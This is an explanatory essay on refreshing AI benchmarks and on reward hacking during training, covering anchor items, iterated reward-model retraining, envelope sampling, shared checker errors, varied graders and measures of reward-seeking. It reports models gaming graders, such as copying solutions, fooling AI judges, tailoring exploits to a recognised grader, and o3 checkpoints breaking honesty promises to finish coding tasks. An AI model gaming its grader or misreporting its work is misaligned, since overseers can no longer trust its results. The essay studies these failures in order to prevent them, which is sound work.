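New questions need as much checking as old ones. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems to create SWE-bench Verified, and the 500 that were kept still had many faults. Repeating that work every month would be very expensive. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), which tests how well AI agents search the web, plans to add new questions only once a year because they are expensive to generate and suitable new facts are scarce. Each update will also remove questions that most leading models can answer without searching. White and colleagues keep costs down by generating many questions automatically and limiting the leaderboard to about 50 models. *LiveClin* (2026), a medical benchmark, found that experts working with AI could write harder questions at lower cost than experts alone.

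Small batches also give noisy scores. SWE-rebench had 57 new tasks in February 2026. According to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench*, Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3% and DeepSeek-V3.2 came sixth with 60.9%. The standard error of a score near 65% on 57 tasks is about 6.3 points, which is larger than the 4.4-point gap between first and sixth place. Comparisons within a month are somewhat more reliable than this suggests, because every model attempts the same tasks. A change from one month to the next has a standard error of about 9 points, so even a 10-point rise could easily be due to chance.

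AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports that the organizers later combined tasks from March, April and part of May into one batch of 110. This reduces the standard error to about 4.5 points, but some tasks are months old by the time anyone uses them. Harbor, a platform for running such tests, lists 860 SWE-rebench tasks. Using all of them would reduce the error to 1.6 points but lose most of the benefit of new questions.

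The most serious cost may be losing track of progress over time. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* argues that replacement doesn't even buy lasting protection in return, since new questions enter training data soon after publication. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, shows how hard it is to compare editions. Version 2.0 has larger tasks and stricter grading. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports scores for the same models on both versions:

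| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |

No fixed adjustment converts one version's scores into the other's. The models whose scores dropped most may have overfitted to the old tasks, or they may be worse at large tasks.

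Developers can report results for each edition separately. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives one score for the 731 public tasks in the original edition of SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, and a second score for 51 hard tasks from the revised edition. This avoids a misleading comparison between editions, but readers can't tell from it how much a newer model has improved.

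### Linking old scores to new ones

Exam boards deal with the same problem by repeating a few questions, called anchor items, in every edition. Since the anchors don't change, a change in how well people answer them reflects a change in ability. The boards can then work out how much harder or easier the other questions are than those in earlier editions.

Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, including 20 anchors. In spring, the average model answers 60% of both the anchors and the other questions. In autumn, a new group of models answers 70% of the anchors but only 58% of the new questions. If ability has risen by 10 points, the new questions must be about 12 points harder, since these models would have answered about 70% of the old ones. The organizers therefore add 12 points to scores on the new questions to put them on the spring scale. (Exam boards normally use a statistical model of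 difficulty instead of adding points, but the principle is the same.)

This adjustment works only if the anchors stay secret, but they are the questions most likely to leak because they are never replaced. If only 4 points of the models' 10-point gain on the anchors came from real improvement and the other 6 came from a leak, the new questions are only 6 points harder. The organizers would still add 12 points to every model's score on the new questions, making those scores 6 points too high, even for models that had never seen an anchor. Without the adjustment, the leak would have raised the average total score by only 0.6 points, because anchors make up a tenth of the test. Anchors therefore let a few permanent questions affect every score, which is the problem that replacement was supposed to solve.

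Organizers can reduce the risk by replacing the anchor questions gradually, so that each edition shares some questions with the one before. But each link between editions adds some error. If every link has an independent error of 2 points, a comparison across nine links has an error of 6 points.

An old AI model with fixed weights has the same ability each time it takes a new edition of an evaluation, unlike a pupil, whose ability changes between tests. It also can't have trained on questions written after its training ended. Organizers can therefore replace every question and use old models to link scores between editions. But the adjustment depends heavily on which model they use. Linking the two versions of FrontierCode through Claude Opus 5.5 would add 9 points to scores on the new version, while linking them through Gemini 4 Argon would add 21. A model that had memorized the old edition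 would make the new one seem harder than it is and inflate every later score. Companies also withdraw old models, and a model that fails almost every new question provides little information about how hard the questions are.

Organizers have begun to design evaluations for comparability. In November 2026, the leaderboard operator Arena introduced "stable score anchoring" for its rankings of AI agents and retired one of its measures in the same update, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026).

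### Flaws that every edition shares

Replacing the questions doesn't help if the new ones have the same fault. When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which had less contamination. Over eight months, the best score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. By July 2026, OpenAI had withdrawn its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If that is right, the top model must have passed some of the broken tasks, since only about 70% are sound.

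Both benchmarks took their tasks and tests from the history of real software projects. Programmers write such tests to check one change, often after long discussions that the model never sees, so the tests can reject other correct solutions. Some tests in the newer benchmark also checked too little and passed incomplete work. A third benchmark built the same way would probably have similar faults, even if its tasks were recent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the project histories.

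Overfitting can also persist after the questions are replaced. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) points out that developers acting in good faith gradually adopt whatever techniques raise scores on a popular benchmark. If each edition has the same format and the same kinds of task, those techniques will keep scores high on questions no model has seen, even if that performance doesn't carry over to other work.

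A fault in the grader can also persist from one edition to the next. *EvoBrowseComp* will have new questions each year, but an AI judge marks the answers, so a model that learned to fool that judge could do so on every new set.

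## Changing the grader during training

When the fault is in the grader, developers can change the grader, since new questions won't help. An exploit then earns reward only until developers switch to a grader that rejects it. But developers have to find a grader's mistakes before they can correct it, and it may make very few on ordinary outputs.

### Retraining the reward model in rounds

The usual approach is iterated training. Developers train a policy against a reward model, collect people's judgments of the new policy's outputs, retrain the reward model with those judgments included, and repeat. Each round trains the reward model on examples of whatever the policy has learned to produce. Meta trained five successive versions of its Llama 2 chat model this way in 2023.

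An invented example shows why one round may not be enough. A reference model gives a good answer 97% of the time and each of three exploits, A, B and C, 1% of the time. People and the reward model would both score the good answer 0. People would score every exploit −1, but the reward model scores A, B and C at 3, 2 and 1. In each round, the developers start again from the reference model and find the best policy for a KL penalty of 0.2. They then label 20 of its outputs and correct the scores of any exploits they see.

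| Policy | Good answer | Exploit A | Exploit B | Exploit C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Round 1 | 0.003% | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| Round 2, A corrected | 0.4% | 0% | 98.9% | 0.7% |
| Round 3, A and B corrected | 40% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Round 4, all corrected | 99.98% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

With twenty labels, developers usually find only the exploit that currently dominates. The first correction fixes that fault, but the policy still gives bad answers more than 99% of the time. Real reward models generalize, so correcting one exploit may also lower the scores of similar ones.

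Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied this process with simulated human feedback in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Over-optimization tended to shrink with each round, but so did the gains. Restarting from the original model each round was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early over-optimization.

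The example suggests one reason. After round 1, only about 1 in 34,000 of the policy's answers is good. If round 2 used this policy as its new reference model, that share would fall to about 1 in 5 million, because exploit B would again outscore the good answer.

The right number of retraining rounds varies between systems. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, retrained lending rules improved for about four rounds and then got worse. Each round also needs new labels and another training run, so developers have a reason to find as many mistakes as possible in each one.

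### Labeling what the optimized model would favor

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proposes envelope sampling, a method that uses a small number of expert labels to correct an AI judge before the final training run. Labeling the reference model's ordinary outputs usually misses rare mistakes, so experts instead label outputs that training might make common.

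Let $h$ be the true objective, $r$ the corrected judge's score and $\rho$ the distribution from which the developers draw outputs to label. If training reaches the best policy under a KL penalty $\beta$, then

$$\text{shortfall}\;\le\;\frac{C}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_\rho(h-r)$$

The shortfall is how much worse the policy does than one trained directly on $h$, counting the KL penalty in both cases. The variance measures how much the corrected judge's error still varies on outputs like those the experts labeled. $C$ is the largest ratio of an output's probability under any policy that training might plausibly produce to its probability under $\rho$. If an exploit makes up 1 in 10,000 of the labeled outputs but could become half of the policy's answers, $C$ is at least 5,000.

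To make $C$ as small as possible, the researchers consider every judge within a set distance of the current one. For each output $x$, they find the highest probability $\bar\pi(x)$ that training on any of those judges would give it. These probabilities add up to some total $Z$. Since $\rho$ has to add up to 1, the ratio $\bar\pi(x)/\rho(x)$ can't be below $Z$ everywhere. The best choice makes it exactly $Z$ for every output:

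$$\rho^*(x)=\frac{\bar\pi(x)}{Z}$$

This is the envelope distribution. Raising one output's score by $\sigma$ multiplies its odds under the trained policy by $e^{\sigma/\beta}$, which matters most for outputs that are still fairly rare. In the example with three exploits, allowing any single score to be wrong by up to 4 points gives each of the four outputs a share of almost 25%. Twenty labels would then include all three exploits about 99% of the time, so the developers could correct them in one round instead of three.

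Developers can train a policy with the uncorrected judge, sample outputs from that policy, and keep the rarer ones more often. They have to assume a limit on how wrong the judge could be, and they usually can't check that assumption.

### One good output and many bad ones

The researchers also work out how many labels the method saves in a simple case. A model can give one good output or any of $K$ bad ones, and the bad ones have a small total probability $\varepsilon$, split equally among them. The judge scores every bad output above the good one by the same margin. A label corrects only the labeled output's score, so the developers have to find all the bad outputs one by one.

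Finding all $K$ bad outputs by random sampling takes about $K\log K$ draws even if every draw is bad, because later draws mostly repeat outputs already found. Sampling from the reference model takes $1/\varepsilon$ times as many draws, since most of them give the good output. With 100 bad outputs and $\varepsilon=1\%$, the average is about 519 draws if every draw is bad, 524 from an envelope spread evenly over all the outputs, and 52,000 from the reference model.

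Missing even one bad output can matter. If the judge overrates that output by 1 point relative to the good one and the KL penalty is 0.1, training raises its share of answers from 0.01% to 69%. The judge would still look accurate on the reference model's outputs, because the bad output is rare among them.

### Clinical notes and agreeable answers

A real judge can learn a general rule from a few labels, which makes the task easier than this. Dandapanthula and colleagues tested that with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored the notes for completeness and tended to overrate those containing plausible but invented vital signs. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, acted as the expert reviewer.

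GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the judge's scoring rubric after receiving eight labeled notes. Those notes came either from the original model or from the envelope. Only 1.6% of the original model's notes had three or more invented vital signs, so eight of its notes had about a 12% chance of including such a note.

| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality according to the reviewer |
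|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labeling ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labeling envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The original judge's completeness score rose in both cases. The two trained models differed in quality by 0.095 (95% interval 0.049 to 0.150). Most of that difference comes from the worse model declining during training, since the better model scored barely above the untrained one. The results are averages over three training runs, and no physician reviewed the notes.

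The other experiment isolates the effect of choosing different outputs to label. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model answered trivia questions after a user said they believed a wrong answer. The researchers allowed only two answers, the correct one and the user's, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The researchers calculated the best policy at a KL penalty of 0.25 instead of training the model.

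The original model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimizing for the uncorrected judge raised this to 37.7%. After 256 labels on ordinary answers, the error rate was still above 33%. The same number of labels on answers drawn from the envelope reduced it to 2.1%. Labeling every possible answer took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the original model. Here too, each label corrected only one answer, so the experiment fits the theory closely but shows little about how well a judge would generalize from the labels.

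Labeling the optimized policy's own outputs, as iterated training does, provides part of the benefit. The researchers found that the envelope's extra weight on rarer outputs was necessary when the judge overrated different bad outputs by different amounts. They leave repeated rounds of envelope sampling to future work.

### How other problems suppress a wrong answer

Developers can also use different graders for different outputs within the same training run. Li and colleagues' multiplication experiments help show what this might achieve, although they used only one checker. Their network had about 100,000 parameters and chose each answer from 100 two-digit strings, few enough for the researchers to calculate the exact probability of every answer throughout training.

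The checker always accepted one wrong answer to each of the 64 problems, but the researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the accepted answers on an average problem. The table gives the change in that share, in percentage points. Adam is a standard method for updating a network's weights.

| Training method | Each wrong answer accepted on one problem | Same wrong answer accepted on all 64 |
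|---|---|---|
| Adam, smaller steps | −10.4 | +2.8 |
| Adam, steps three times as large | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| GRPO, with sampled answers | −10.3 | +66.3 |

In the ten runs behind the +2.8, the final share ranged widely, from 2% to 56%, with a median of 11%, slightly below the starting level. So with small steps, the shared wrong answer usually did better than the unshared ones without becoming more common. With much larger steps, training amplified even wrong answers accepted on a single problem. At every step size where training remained stable, sharing a wrong answer across more problems made it more common relative to the alternative.

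The explanation is that all the problems use the same weights. Reinforcement learning compares each answer's reward with the model's average reward, which here is its pass rate $V$. A wrong answer therefore gets a push of $1-V$ on problems where the checker accepts it, and $-V$ where it doesn't. If the model gives the answer equally often on every problem, and the checker accepts it on a share $u$ of them, the average push is

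$$u(1-V)+(1-u)(-V)=u-V$$

Training makes an answer accepted on 60% of problems more likely while the model passes half the time, then less likely once it passes 90%. This simplification omits the updates from each individual problem, which tend to favor whichever accepted answer is already more likely. Those updates partly explain why step size matters.

Whether training encourages or discourages a wrong answer depends on how often the model gives it on problems where it would be accepted and on problems where it would be rejected, and on how strongly those problems share weights. A problem where the answer would be rejected can't discourage it if the model never gives that answer there. In an experiment where every problem had its own copy of the network, the number of problems that shared a wrong answer made almost no difference.

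This also explains why a stronger KL penalty reduced accuracy when each wrong answer worked on only one problem. Training on the other 63 problems was removing the wrong answers, and the penalty preserved them. The penalty probably also held back correct answers that started out rare. At a penalty of 0.3, a correct answer that starts at 1% probability rises to only about 22% under the formula for the best policy.

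Li and colleagues then compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors from a checker. One removed a single wrong answer that the checker accepted on every problem, and the other removed wrong answers that it accepted on only one problem each. Fixing the shared error left the model 8 percentage points more accurate with small steps and 38 points more accurate with larger ones. The two repairs would have looked equally good by a simple count of the checker's errors.

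They suggest this may help explain why studies disagree about whether training amplifies cheating. In Countdown-Code, rewriting the checking code works on every problem, while exploiting a gap in a test suite may work on only one. They haven't tested this idea on real language models, where shared errors are usually the same kind of mistake rather than identical strings.

### What a mix of graders can cancel

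The same reasoning suggests that when developers use several graders, those that reject an exploit can suppress it even if another accepts it. Suppose developers pick one of five graders at random for each answer, and an exploit fools only one of the five, so it passes 20% of the time. Training makes the exploit rarer if the model's ordinary answers pass half the time, but more common if they pass only 5% of the time. Varying the grader therefore gives the least protection on hard problems, where coding models already cheat most.

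Picking one of the five graders at random gives the same reward, on average, as averaging all five scores, so neither method can cancel an error that all the graders share. Changing the grader can remove a shared error only if a later grader uses new information, such as examples of the exploit labeled by experts.

### Learning to recognize the grader

The main objection to varied graders is that the policy may learn to recognize them. Suppose each of the five graders in the example has a different loophole. A policy that always uses the first grader's loophole passes 20% of the time, while a policy that identifies the grader and uses the matching loophole always passes. With a single grader, the policy would gain nothing by recognizing it, because the same loophole would always work.

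*Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that a model trained on alternating objectives may develop a general strategy, behave differently in each environment, or keep replacing one strategy with another, depending partly on how easily it can tell the environments apart. Iterated training could produce the last outcome if each new reward model only replaces the old exploit with a new one.

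A policy could also learn a more general habit, called reward-seeking, of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. In that model, with enough diversity, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it starts out very rare.

The basic argument is that a trick for one environment gets reinforced only there, while a general strategy gets reinforced everywhere. Suppose a trick starts out 10,000 times as common as reward-seeking, and each unit of training multiplies the odds of a successful strategy by $e$. After 20 units in one environment where both strategies succeed, the trick is still 10,000 times as common. If the developers divide the same 20 units among four environments that each need a different trick, each trick's odds grow about 150-fold. The odds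 of reward-seeking grow about 485 million-fold, enough to make it more common than any of the tricks. These numbers are invented. The argument also applies to useful general skills such as arithmetic.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers report testing it on several training pipelines and models. They want such measurements to give people a common basis for testing arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. The argument that varied training favors reward-seeking could be tested this way.

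### Measuring reward-seeking

A model that does what its developers want and one that does whatever the grader rewards behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by changing what a model believes. The researchers fine-tune two copies of the model on about 9,200 synthetic documents each, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learns that the grader rewards a certain coding style and that users prefer the opposite. The other copy learns the reverse.

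If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rates at which the two copies use the style, the measure of reward-seeking is

$$\Delta=\log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means the model tends to follow the grader. The opposing preferences matter because a model told only what the grader likes might assume that users like it too. The researchers put the beliefs into the training documents because a model might recognize a preference stated in the prompt as a test. They checked the method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively, and it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

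They then applied it to checkpoints from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, though the trend varied between evaluations. Preferences between other authorities, such as users and EU law, changed comparatively little.

One test measured whether a model would break an explicit promise to be honest in order to finish a coding task. In one condition, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who preferred honesty. In the other, they described the reverse.

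| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. It raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b.

The o3 results are good evidence that reward-seeking increased during that run. But the checkpoints differ in how much training they had, and the researchers didn't compare one grader with several, so the results don't show that using a variety of graders caused the increase. A direct test would train copies of the same model for equal lengths of time, some with one grader and some with many, and then use this method to measure reward-seeking in all of them.

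The increase may not happen in every training run either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026) tried to replicate the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the increase. This was a course project on a different model, so it casts more doubt on a general rule than on the o3 result.

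### Keeping the grader unpredictable

Developers can best answer the objection by varying the graders without revealing which one will score an answer. If they choose the grader at random after the model has answered, and nothing in the prompt depends on that choice, the model can't match its exploit to the grader and can at most aim for a high average score across the graders. Rentschler and Roberts's evaluator, which knew the correct answers to only some of the problems, benefited from the same kind of uncertainty.

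If the graders used during training all check for the same goal and differ only in their blind spots, the policy can satisfy all of them only by doing the task properly. But if one rewards brevity and another rewards detail, the policy scores higher by detecting which one is grading it, even if neither has a loophole.

Hiding the choice of grader is harder when the task reveals how it will be scored. A model can usually tell that unit tests will check a program and that a person or an AI judge will read an essay. According to Anthropic's research on Claude Fable 5, cited by Højmark and colleagues, the model's internal activity distinguishes environments that are easier to exploit from harder ones. Randomly assigning tests or judges within each kind of task would still hide which ones a model faces, but not the weaknesses common to all the tests or all the judges.
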